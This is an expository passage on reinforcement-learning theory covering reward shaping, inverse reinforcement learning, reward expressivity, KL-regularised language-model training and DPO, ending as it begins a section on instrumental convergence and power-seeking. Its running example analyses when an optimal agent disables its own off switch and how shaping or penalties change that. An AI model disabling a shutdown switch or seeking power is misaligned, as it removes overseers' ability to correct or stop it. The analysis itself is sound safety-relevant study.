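Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied a third and less obvious change, potential-based shaping. The designer gives each state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and uses the rewards

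$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\Phi(f(s,a)) - \Phi(s).$$

The agent receives the discounted potential of the state it enters and pays the potential of the state it leaves. To find the new optimal values, put the table $Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$ into the Bellman optimality equation for the new rewards. With $s' = f(s,a)$, the right-hand side is

$$r(s,a) + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'}\big[\,Q^*(s',a') - \Phi(s')\,\big].$$

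Since $\Phi(s')$ doesn't depend on $a'$, it comes out of the maximum and cancels. What remains is $r(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') - \Phi(s)$, which equals $Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. The table therefore solves the equation. As the equation has only one solution, the optimal Q-function for the new rewards is

$$Q'(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s).$$

Every action in a state loses the same amount, so the same actions are optimal and the action gaps don't change.

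Suppose a designer wants to discourage the agent from entering Working and sets $\Phi(\text{Working}) = -5$, with zero for the other states. At $\gamma = 0.9$:

| Action | Old reward | Shaping term | New reward | $Q^*$ | $Q'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| serve | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| disable | 0 | −4.5 | −4.5 | 9 | 9 |
| continue | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 10 | 15 |
| stop | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| stay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

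Disabling the switch now gives an immediate reward of $-4.5$, but its Q-value is still $-4.5 + 0.9 \times 15 = 9$. The agent recovers the 4.5 by receiving an extra 0.5 each time it continues, which has a discounted sum of $9 \times 0.5 = 4.5$. No other potential would deter the agent from disabling the switch either.

A plain penalty $c$ on "disable" has no refund, so disabling is worth $9 - c$. The agent serves once $c$ exceeds 5, the action gap in Start. (To set such a payment exactly, a designer has to know the Q-values, an idea that some shutdown proposals use.)

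Along any path, the discounted shaping terms cancel in pairs and leave only $-\Phi(s_0)$, which is the same for every policy, so suboptimal policies keep their order too. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, cautions that loops can still earn shaping reward. In the example, the "continue" loop earns 0.5 on every pass, but this gives no policy an advantage.

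Rewarding an agent for progress often makes an unintended policy optimal. Klassen (2016) describes in slides a simulated bicycle that earned a reward for moving towards its goal and learned to ride in circles. If the designer instead uses minus the distance to the goal as a potential, the agent loses as much reward by moving away as it gained by approaching, apart from discounting.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. As Bahrpeyma states it, only shaping and positive scaling preserve the optimal policies for all transitions and original rewards. In a known process, many other changes also preserve them. At $\gamma = 0.9$, for example, the reward for serving can rise from 4 to 8 without changing what the agent should do.

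### What shaping does to learning

Designers use shaping because it changes how quickly an agent finds the optimal policy. Bahrpeyma describes a 2003 result by Wiewiora that compares two Q-learning agents. An agent that starts with a table of zeros and receives shaped rewards makes the same choices as one that starts with $\Phi(s)$ in every entry for $s$ and receives the original rewards. This holds if the agents act greedily, with or without occasional random actions.

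The ideal potential is $V^*$. In the off-switch example at $\gamma = 0.9$, it gives shaped rewards of −5 for serving, 0 for disabling, 0 for continuing and −10 for stopping. These are the advantages under the optimal policy, so an agent that looks only at its immediate reward acts optimally. The Q-learner that never explored and got stuck serving would succeed with these rewards. If it serves in its first run, the entry for "serve" falls to −5, so it disables the switch in the next run.

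Designers don't know $V^*$ in advance, so they have to guess the potentials. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) takes its potentials from a model that processes images and text, and keeps improving them during training. These revisions leave the optimal policies unchanged if the potential subtracted when the agent leaves a state has the same value as the one added when it arrived.

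A bad guess doesn't change the optimal policies, but *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that it can make learning arbitrarily slower. When experimenters forced the Q-learner to disable the switch, it had to continue six times in the first forced run before a second try could lead it to rank disabling above serving. With $\Phi(\text{Working}) = -5$ it has to continue ten times, and with $\Phi(\text{Working}) = -1000$ fifty times.

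Practical systems may also depart from the theorem's conditions. *TACO* (2026) uses potential differences to reward language-model agents for individual tool calls. It uses the theorem to justify the form of the reward but claims no guarantee for the whole method, partly because training normalises rewards across groups of runs.

### Changes that only look harmless

Suppose a designer adds a bonus $k$ for every step the agent doesn't spend in Off, perhaps to stop training runs from ending early. This looks like adding a constant, but "stay" doesn't receive it. At $\gamma = 0.5$ the agent originally serves, because serving is worth 4 and disabling is worth 1. With the bonus, serving is worth $4 + k$, and disabling is worth

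$$k + 0.5 \times \frac{1+k}{1-0.5} = 1 + 2k.$$

Disabling the switch becomes optimal once $k$ exceeds 3. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which studies rewards written by language models, also warns about repeated bonuses in tasks that can end.

A penalty for each step has the opposite effect. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a penalty of 1 per step, like the one that makes a robot hurry through a maze, would reduce the value of serving to 3 and the value of disabling to −1, so the agent would serve. Any penalty above $5/9$ is enough to make serving optimal. An evaluator who ignored the penalty as a detail of training would predict the wrong behaviour.

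Another mistake is to reward the agent for reaching valuable states without penalizing it for leaving them. At $\gamma = 0.5$, the optimal values are 4 for Start, 2 for Working and 0 for Off. If the designer adds the value of the next state to each reward, continuing gives a reward of 3 per step, so Working is worth 6. Disabling is then worth $2 + 0.5 \times 6 = 5$, more than the 4 for serving. Working was valuable only because it led to later rewards, but the agent now also gets a reward for being there. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) discusses many rewards of this kind and adds that they can also speed up learning, which makes them tempting to use.

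Correct shaping can still change the optimal policy if the simulator ends the run too early. Suppose $\Phi(\text{Off}) = 10$ and the other potentials are zero. At $\gamma = 0.9$, serving gives a reward of $4 + 9 = 13$, and each later step in Off gives $-1$. After discounting, these later rewards add up to $-9$ and cancel the added 9. If the simulator stops as soon as the agent reaches Off, the 9 is never canceled. Serving is then worth 13 and disabling 9, so the agent serves. The usual remedy is to set the potential to zero in every terminal state. To test an implementation on a small process, we can compute $Q' - Q^*$ for every action and check that the difference is the same for all actions in a state. Here it is 9 for serving and 0 for disabling, which reveals the error.

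### Which rewards make a policy optimal

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of finding which rewards would make a given behaviour optimal. Slides from McGill University (2024) trace the problem to Kalman, who posed a version for control systems in 1964.

Suppose an observer sees the agent serve and knows the transitions and that $\gamma = 0.9$, but not the rewards. The value of a fixed policy is linear in the rewards, with discounted visit counts as coefficients. Serving is therefore optimal from Start exactly if

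$$r_{\text{serve}} + 9\,r_{\text{stay}} \;\ge\; r_{\text{disable}} + 9\,r_{\text{continue}},$$

$$r_{\text{serve}} + 9\,r_{\text{stay}} \;\ge\; r_{\text{disable}} + 0.9\,r_{\text{stop}} + 8.1\,r_{\text{stay}}.$$

The original rewards violate the first inequality, since 4 is less than 9. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterise all the rewards that make a given complete policy optimal. Their condition is the one-step test with the rewards as unknowns. If rewards depend only on the state, the immediate reward cancels, as Oh derives in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The policy's action must then lead to a next state that is at least as valuable, under that policy, as the next state any other action leads to.

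If all rewards are zero, both inequalities become $0 \ge 0$. The same is true for any other policy, so every policy is optimal and no behaviour can rule out zero reward. Ng and Russell therefore need another rule for choosing among the solutions. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, they favour rewards that are non-zero in only a few states.

Even sensible-looking solutions can disagree about what the agent will do next. Each of these changes to the original rewards explains why the agent serves:

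- Serving pays 10.
- Staying in Off pays 2 per step.
- Disabling the switch costs 6.

If a fault disabled the switch and put the agent in Working, the agent would continue under the first and third explanations but stop under the second, because there stopping would be worth 18 and continuing would be worth 10.

Asking people about their preferences can narrow down the possible reward weights. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) starts with a region of possible weights and shrinks it with each answer. For example, an operator who prefers the run that serves over the run that disables the switch and continues supplies the first inequality above.

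### How far behaviour determines the reward

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much ambiguity remains even with unlimited data. For an observer who knows all the optimal policies, a second reward function $r_2$ fits as well as the true one exactly if there are numbers $\Psi(s)$ with

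$$r_2(s,a) + \gamma\,\Psi(f(s,a)) \le \Psi(s),$$

where equality holds for the optimal actions and no others. $\Psi$ is then the optimal value function for $r_2$. The observer can choose any value for each state and any positive loss for each non-optimal action, so optimal behaviour says very little about the rewards.

An agent that makes mistakes can reveal more. A Boltzmann-rational agent takes each action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta A^*(s,a)}$, so costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. In the off-switch example with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\beta = 1$, it serves in about one run in 149. An observer who knows $\beta$ can work back from this frequency to the action gap of 5, and in the same way to every advantage. By the definitions of $Q^*$ and the advantage,

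$$r(s,a) = A^*(s,a) + V^*(s) - \gamma\,V^*(f(s,a)).$$

Two reward functions with the same advantages therefore differ only by shaping, and the potential is the difference between their optimal value functions. Skalse and colleagues prove the result for random transitions, where rewards that depend on the next state add another ambiguity. If the observer doesn't know $\beta$, the scale of the rewards is also unknown.

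Comparisons between paths show the same effect. If a person always picks the path with the higher return, their choices show only the order of the returns. If the person makes Boltzmann-type errors with $\beta = 1$, they choose a path with a return of 4 over one with a return of 9 in 0.7% of cases, and over one with a return of 5 in 27%. Because the error rates depend on the sizes of the differences, enough comparisons of path fragments determine the reward of every possible transition exactly. This holds only if the errors have the assumed form, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real people rarely fit such models.

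Ambiguity in the reward that is harmless in one environment can matter in another. Suppose an observer recovers the shaped rewards from the table above, with 1.5 for continuing and 5 for stopping. These rewards give the right policy in the original process. But in an environment where the agent can continue only once before going to Off, an agent that maximizes them will stop, although the true reward is 1 for continuing and 0 for stopping. Skalse and colleagues prove that when rewards can depend on the next state, even exact knowledge of the Q-function in one environment puts no constraint on the expected rewards of actions whose transitions differ in the new one.

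### Which behaviour a reward can single out

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, show that a designer who lists the acceptable policies cannot always find a reward that makes exactly those policies optimal. In one of their examples, the acceptable policies are those that always move an agent on a grid in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

Sometimes no reward can make all the policies a designer accepts optimal without making other policies optimal too. Suppose an agent alternates between states A and B whatever it does, and can choose left or right in each. The designer accepts only "always left" and "always right". Any reward that made both of these optimal would also make "left in A, right in B" optimal, because combining two optimal policies state by state gives another optimal policy.

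Relaxing the requirement doesn't help. Suppose the designer only wants the acceptable policies to have higher returns than the others. Each return is a contribution from the action in A plus a contribution from the action in B. The returns of "always left" and "always right" therefore have the same sum as the returns of the two mixed policies, and the first two can't both be higher than the last two. (Abel and colleagues draw the mirror image of this case, where the agent should take a different action in each state.)

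*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows that a set of policies is the optimal set for some reward if and only if there is a list of permitted actions for each state and the set consists of all policies that use only those actions. A reward of 0 for permitted actions and −1 for all others makes exactly this set optimal. Any single deterministic policy can therefore be the only optimal one, but a policy that plays rock, paper and scissors at random cannot.

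Abel and colleagues judge policies by their value at the starting state, so no reward can make "serve, stop" better than "serve, continue", because both follow the same path from Start.

Their algorithm decides whether a suitable reward exists and returns one if it does. It compares the visit counts of the acceptable policies with those of policies that differ from them in one action, and solves the resulting linear inequalities. They tried it on random sets of policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also prove that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

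When no reward expresses a task, a designer can often fix this by changing the state. For example, if the state records the agent's first direction, a reward of −1 for departing from it expresses the task "always go in the same direction". A designer can also use a reward with several components. Miura (2023) shows in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* that such rewards can characterise every non-degenerate set of deterministic policies.

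### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. If any set of policies counts as a goal, the examples above refute it. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, instead define a goal as a preference between histories, or between lotteries over histories, and ask what the preference must satisfy. They need five axioms:

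- Completeness: of any two options, one is preferable or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: preferences never go round in a circle.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is preferable.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step $t$ in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1.

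The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of choice under uncertainty, and they give each history $h$ a utility $u(h)$. They already allow a reward, namely the rise in utility at each step, but this reward may depend on the entire history. With the fifth axiom it depends only on the current step:

$$u(t \text{ followed by } h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

This has the form of a Bellman equation, except that the discount can vary from step to step. Bowling and colleagues prove that such a reward exists if and only if all five axioms hold, and the theorem now has a version in Lean. The goal "always the same direction" violates the fifth axiom, which says that putting the same step in front of two histories can weaken or erase a preference between them but can't reverse it. With this goal, the designer prefers going left over going right after a step to the left,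 but has the opposite preference after a step to the right.

The hypothesis then depends on whether reasonable goals satisfy the axioms, and some don't. The operators described earlier, who let the agent disable its switch in at most 10% of runs, prefer serving every time, with a return of 4, to disabling every time, which breaks the limit. Suppose each option is mixed with serving, with 90% of the weight on serving. The first mixture still has a return of 4, while the second disables the switch in 10% of runs and has a return of 4.5. The second is within the limit and has the higher return, so the operators now prefer it, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues make the same point about constraints with a different example.

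Completeness is also open to doubt. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that a reward can't represent incomparable goals, which justice and mercy may be for some people. Irrational human behaviour is a weaker objection because, as Bowling and colleagues reply, people can have a coherent goal and still pursue it badly.

When the objective accounts for risk, the best action may depend on how much reward the agent has already collected. Adding that amount to the state often helps. But *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) shows that, even with this addition, no reward function can express some objectives, although a form of dynamic programming that tracks the whole distribution of returns can optimise some of them.

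Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, propose treating reward as a language whose meaning is the preference over policies it expresses. Shaping then changes the form but keeps the meaning, like turning an active sentence into a passive one. They list average reward, constraints and Blackwell optimality among the goal languages that can express more than ordinary discounted reward, but leave open which axioms a goal should satisfy.

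Strict priorities are also on their list, and *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops axioms for them. For example, an agent might be required never to disable its switch and, subject to that, to collect as much reward as possible. This priority violates continuity, because no gain in reward makes up for even a tiny chance of disabling the switch. In the off-switch example, a large enough ordinary penalty for disabling the switch produces the same behaviour. The penalty must exceed 5 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 95 at $\gamma = 0.99$, and no finite penalty is enough for every discount factor below 1.

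## Language-model training as a deterministic decision process

Developers who train a language model on rewards treat it as a policy that chooses one token at a time. The resulting decision process is deterministic in the sense used so far, but it has no loops, and the policy is normally random. Training often also penalizes departures from an earlier model, and this penalty changes which policy is optimal.

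### Text generation as a decision process

Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, define the process as follows:

- The state is the prompt followed by the tokens generated so far.
- The action is the next token.
- The transition appends that token to the text. A special end token leads to an absorbing state with no further reward.
- The reward is 0 for every token except the end token, which earns the score of the complete response.

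The score can come from a verifier, such as a program that checks a mathematical answer, or from a reward model, a network trained on people's comparisons of responses. The Markov condition holds because the state contains the whole history.

In a small example, the vocabulary has two tokens, a and b, and every response is exactly two tokens long, so no end token is needed. A verifier gives a reward of 1 to "ab" and 0 to "aa", "ba" and "bb". Without any penalty, the optimal policy chooses a and then b, for a return of 1.

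No run visits a state twice, because every token makes the text longer. The states form a tree, with one path from the prompt to each of them. Papagiannis, Grama and Szpankowski (2026) point out in *The Optimal Decoder is Tilted Temperature* that one backward sweep from the complete responses then gives a value for every prefix, even if the score arrives only at the end. This sweep is infeasible for a real model, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ responses of ten tokens. So training has to work from samples, and the network has to generalise to texts it has never produced.

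If responses have a maximum length, we can safely set $\gamma = 1$, since every return is a finite sum. The state also contains the time step, which a finite horizon requires, because the number of tokens used so far can be counted from the text. (If the limit applies only to the response, the state must mark where the prompt ends.) Without a limit, the model might never choose the end token, and the undiscounted equations could again have spurious solutions.

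Discounting would change the task by making the return for a correct answer depend on its length. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a correct answer that ends on the 100th token would have return 0.37, and one that ends on the 1,000th would have return 0.00004. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that some implementations estimate advantages with a discount slightly below 1 to reduce noise, but leave the final reward undiscounted.

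The task also includes a rule for responses that reach the length limit. *Hista and Numca* (2026) treats such a response as finished and scores it. In Han and Hu's definition, only the end token earns the score, so a response cut off at the limit would earn nothing.

### Credit for individual tokens

The value of an unfinished text under a fixed policy is the expected score of the finished text. If the model in the small example chooses both tokens uniformly at random, the value is 0.25 at the start, 0.5 after *a* and 0 after *b*. Writing *a* first therefore has an advantage of 0.25, and writing *a* again has an advantage of −0.5.

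Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common training method, uses a second network called a critic to estimate such values. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) makes the critic more accurate by giving it other responses to the same prompt and their rewards as input.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) uses no critic. It samples several responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's mean score from each score, divides by the standard deviation, and assigns the result to every token of the response. If the group contains each of the four possible responses once, "ab" gets 1.73 and the others get −0.58. Both tokens of "aa" get −0.58, although the first was a good choice. Averaged over the two responses that begin with "a", the first token gets 0.58, which has the right sign but takes more samples to detect.

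### Tools and users

An agent that calls tools or talks to a user doesn't write all the text in its state. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Li and colleagues, 2026) models this with transitions that are deterministic while the agent writes and random when it finishes a turn and a tool or user adds text. The process stays deterministic if the tool is a calculator, because its output depends only on what the agent sent, but generally not if the reply comes from a live search engine or a human user. When the reply is random, the Q-function has to average over the possible replies, and a single good score may be due to luck.

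States that contain the full text still never repeat within a run, but coarser states can. Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *Solving the Recurring Decisions of LLM Agents*, studied simulated telephone-support conversations and recorded only facts such as the type of problem and which checks remained. Almost every conversation contained messages that the agent had never sent before, but on new tasks it almost never met a new state. They could therefore estimate the outcome probabilities and solve the process with ordinary dynamic programming. The solved policy completed 79% of tasks without a language model. When the open model Qwen3.8-27B handled the turns that the policy did not, the model's success rate rose from 29% to 96%. The policy is optimal only for the states that Vatsa and Eiers chose, and the method helped little with software issues, where most of the work is writing.

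### A penalty for departing from a reference model

Developers often want training to raise the score without changing the model too much. They keep a frozen copy from before this stage, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and penalise departures from it. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which in state $s$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, \log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)},$$

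with natural logarithms. It is zero if the two models give every token the same probability, and positive otherwise. If the reference chooses between two tokens evenly and the new model chooses one of them 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.37.

Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \left( r(s_t,a_t) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} \right)\right],$$

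where $\beta > 0$ sets the strength of the penalty. Shen and colleagues note that PPO usually includes the penalty in each token's reward, while GRPO subtracts it separately from the objective.

The penalty depends on how likely the policy was to choose the token, so it isn't a reward function $r(s,a)$. The theorem that the optimal policies are the greedy ones therefore doesn't apply.

### Soft values and the optimal policy

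Let $V(s)$ now be the highest value of the penalised objective from state $s$. This is the soft value. As before, let $Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(f(s,a))$, with $V = 0$ once the response is complete. In each state, the model has to choose probabilities that maximise

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\left[\, Q(s,a) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} \right].$$

Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, solves this problem by comparing $\pi$ with one particular distribution. Define

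$$Z(s) = \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}, \qquad g(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}}{Z(s)}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $Q(s,a) = \beta \log\big(g(a \mid s)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\big) + \beta \log Z(s)$. If we substitute this into the objective, the reference probabilities cancel, which leaves

$$\beta \log Z(s) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, g).$$

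Only the second term depends on $\pi$, and it is largest, at zero, exactly when $\pi = g$. Hence

$$V(s) = \beta \log \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}, \qquad \pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\beta}.$$

These, together with the definition of $Q$, are the soft Bellman equations. In the ordinary Bellman equations, the value is the maximum of $Q$. The soft value lies between that maximum and the average of $Q$ under the reference model.

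The optimal policy is unique, because each state has only one best distribution. *Advantage Matching* (2026) derives uniqueness from the strict concavity of the objective. The optimal policy is also random, because it gives some probability to every token that the reference model might write, however bad the token is. No ordinary reward could require a random policy, because a process with an ordinary reward always has a deterministic optimal policy. As $\beta$ goes to 0, the soft value approaches the maximum and the policy approaches a reward-maximising one.

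Under the optimal policy, the ratio of the probabilities of any two actions $a$ and $b$ is their ratio under the reference policy multiplied by $e^{(Q(s,a)-Q(s,b))/\beta}$. Suppose the reference policy in the off-switch example disables the switch in one run in 1,000, and the penalty applies only to the agent's choice in Start. At $\gamma = 0.9$, disabling the switch is still worth 9 and the other action 4. The optimal agent disables the switch in 1.2% of runs at $\beta = 2$, in 13% at $\beta = 1$ and in 96% at $\beta = 0.5$. Without the penalty, it always disables the switch. Predicting the optimal policy therefore requires specifying $\beta$ and the reference policy as well as the rewards.

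### The two-token example

Take the verifier that rewards only "ab", a uniform reference model, and $\beta = 0.5$. Working backwards gives:

| Text so far | $Q$ of a | $Q$ of b | Soft value | Probability of a | Probability of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 | 0.717 | 0.119 | 0.881 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (none) | 0.717 | 0 | 0.477 | 0.807 | 0.193 |

For instance, the soft value after "a" is $0.5 \log(0.5 \times e^0 + 0.5 \times e^2) = 0.717$. The optimal model writes "a" first with probability 0.807 and then "b" with probability 0.881, so it produces "ab" with probability $0.807 \times 0.881 = 0.711$.

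Its expected reward is 0.711 and its penalty is 0.234. The difference, 0.477, is the soft value at the start. A model that always wrote "ab" would have a reward of 1 and a penalty of $0.5 \log 4 = 0.693$, for a difference of 0.307. The reference model has an expected reward of 0.25 and no penalty.

Using the ordinary $Q^*$ in the formula would be a mistake because, as Zhang points out, it leaves out future penalties. At the start, the ordinary values of a and b are 1 and 0, so the model would write a with probability 0.881, which lowers the total to 0.468.

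### Checking against the whole-response formula

Multiplying the optimal token probabilities along a response makes the intermediate soft values cancel. What remains is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y')/\beta}},$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response and $R$ its score. In the example all four responses have reference probability 0.25, so the probability of "ab" is $e^2/(e^2 + 3) = 0.711$, as before. At $\beta = 1$ it is 0.475, and at $\beta = 0.1$ it is 0.9999. If several responses tie for the highest score, the limit as $\beta$ goes to 0 keeps them in the reference model's proportions.

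*PITA* (2025) gives the matching formula for the soft value of any deterministic process, $V(s) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e^{R/\beta}]$, where the expectation is over the reference model's completions of the text from $s$. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) uses this formula to estimate the soft value of a prompt from responses sampled from the reference model, without a critic.

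The shortcut can fail when tool outputs are random, as Zhang shows with a process that has only one action. To use numbers similar to those above, suppose the model can only call a tool that succeeds half the time and gives a reward of 1 when it does. The value is 0.5, since the model has no choice to make. The formula for $V$ would give 0.717, and the whole-response formula would raise the tool's success rate to 88%, which no policy can do. The soft Bellman equations remain correct if $Q$ averages over the tool's outputs.

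Zhang's method penalises departures from a reference model, which is the model that generated the latest data rather than a fixed starting model. If training solved the whole-response problem exactly in each round and then used the result as the new reference, the exponent after $n$ rounds would be $nR/\beta$. In the example, "ab" would have probability 0.711 after one round, 0.948 after two and 0.993 after three. A penalty with a moving reference therefore slows the approach to a reward-maximising policy but doesn't prevent it.

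Some developers drop the penalty. *Bottom-up Policy Optimization* (2025) sets $\beta = 0$, which restores the ordinary optimality equations. Many such methods still clip their updates, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set proportion. Oh and colleagues argue clipping works like a KL penalty. Their proof assumes the trained model stays close to the reference model. But clipping normally limits the distance from the model that produced the latest data, so small changes can add up over many rounds.

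### Reading a language model as a Q-function

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) claimed in *From r to Q* that a language model is always the optimal soft Q-function for some reward. They were studying Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on human comparisons between pairs of responses, without a separate reward model. DPO's original derivation treated a whole response as one action, and they extended it to treat each token as an action.

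A network computes a number called a logit for each possible next token, and the token's probability is proportional to $e^{\text{logit}}$. The optimal soft policy has the same form if the logit is $Q(s,a)/\beta + \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)$. Rafailov and colleagues include the reference term in their Q-function, so their $Q$ is $\beta$ times the logit.

To find a reward for which a given model $\pi$ is optimal, set

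$$r(s,a) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}.$$

With this reward, every soft value is $\beta \log \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = \beta \log 1 = 0$, and the optimal policy is $\pi$. The construction requires only a reference model that gives positive probability to every token $\pi$ can produce. It also works for a model trained to give wrong answers, in which case the reward favours wrong answers. The claim therefore doesn't identify the reward used in training or show that the model pursues it.

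DPO applies the construction to a reward inferred from people's choices between responses. It assumes that people choose between two responses with Boltzmann-type errors, so the probability of choosing one depends only on the difference between their scores. By the whole-response formula, a response's score is $\beta$ times the sum of its token log-ratios, plus the soft value of the prompt. The soft value cancels when both responses answer the same prompt, so the comparisons can train the token probabilities directly. Rafailov and colleagues prove that every reward consistent with such comparisons can take this log-ratio form without changing the preferences it implies.

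In the two-token example, the optimal model's log-ratios give a reward of 0.24 to a and then 0.28 to b. They add up to 0.523, which is the true reward of 1 minus the soft value of 0.477. The other three responses each total −0.477, so the differences between responses match those in the true reward. However, the log-ratios spread the reward over both tokens, while the true reward comes entirely at the second. The log-ratios are the true reward after potential-based shaping with the soft values as potentials, so they are advantages.

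Token probabilities don't fully determine the Q-function. Adding 5 to both logits after the prefix *a* leaves the probabilities unchanged but raises both Q-values by $5\beta$. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) states the general result that an optimal policy determines its Q-function only up to an additive constant for each state.

In small experiments in 2024, Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, to summarise Reddit posts. In one example, they changed a summary's \$38,000 job offer to \$250,000 and its entry-level position to a management position. The log-ratios identified the false statements, although the training data compared only whole summaries. They also searched for responses with a high total probability under the trained model, which should be equivalent to searching for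 a high return. Keeping five candidates at a time improved win rates by 10–15%, but keeping more made the summaries much longer and worse.

### How later work uses and qualifies the claim

Wu, Liang and colleagues (2025) extend the claim to any language model, however it was trained, in *Self-Guided Process Reward Optimization with Redefined Step-wise Advantage for Process Reinforcement Learning*. They conclude that a model can assign credit to its own tokens. Their method sums the log-ratios up to each point in a response, compares the sums across responses to the same prompt, and adds the result to GRPO's advantage. Test accuracy was 12.9% higher than with GRPO alone. This result supports the method more than the argument for it, because at the start of training the model equals its reference, so every log-ratio is zero and the model has no credit to assign. Information about the task has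 to come from the verifier's scores, which the method keeps.

*VIMPO* (2026) uses those scores more directly. It expresses the values of unfinished texts through log-ratios and trains the model to make these values consistent with the final reward. This gives each token a separate advantage without a critic.

Zhang proves that the log-ratios equal the optimal soft advantages after an exact fit, but warns that this need not hold for a model partway through training. Suppose the model in the example so far writes a first with probability 0.6, follows a with b with probability 0.7, and still chooses evenly after b. Its log-ratios put "ab" above "aa" by 0.42, where the true difference is 1, and "ba" above "aa" by 0.05, although both have a score of 0. The model is optimal for a reward other than the verifier's.

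An exact fit is hard to reach with limited data. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) accepts that DPO can in theory find the optimal token-level policy, but points out that labels for whole responses don't show which partial response is better.

For agents that use tools, Oh and colleagues show that part of the result still holds when transitions are random. The log-ratio no longer gives the reward, because the value of the state after a tool call can differ from its expected value. It still gives the optimal advantage exactly, because the formula for $\pi^*$ in a single state holds for any transitions. They used log-ratios between publicly released models and their reference models to choose the best of eight attempts at a task, to predict whether an attempt would succeed, and to find the step where it went wrong. In the first two uses, the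 log-ratios did better than reward models trained for the purpose.

The theorem only partly explains these results, because it assumes that the released model is exactly optimal relative to the reference model used in the comparison. Developers rarely publish intermediate models, so Oh and colleagues had to use the available pairs. They report that the method works poorly when the two models are too different, because general differences between them dominate the log-ratios, or when they are too similar, because the log-ratios contain too little information.

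## What optimal policies show about shutdown and power

In the off-switch example, an optimal agent disables its switch at $\gamma = 0.9$, but only because of the rewards we gave it. AI safety researchers also want to predict the behaviour of agents whose rewards nobody has written yet. Many suspect that agents with very different goals would all resist shutdown and gather resources, because both help with almost any goal. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* makes this hypothesis, usually called instrumental convergence, precise by holding the transitions fixed, letting the rewards vary, and counting how many reward functions favour each option.

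### POWER as average optimal value

The paper puts rewards on states. Each reward function $R$ then has its own set of optimal policies and its own optimal values $V^*_R$. If the agent can do well from a state under many reward functions, the state gives it power in an everyday sense. The paper therefore averages over reward functions and defines

$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_R\big[\,V^*_R(s) - R(s)\,\big].$$

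Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor in front turns the remaining value into an average reward per step, which stays bounded as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

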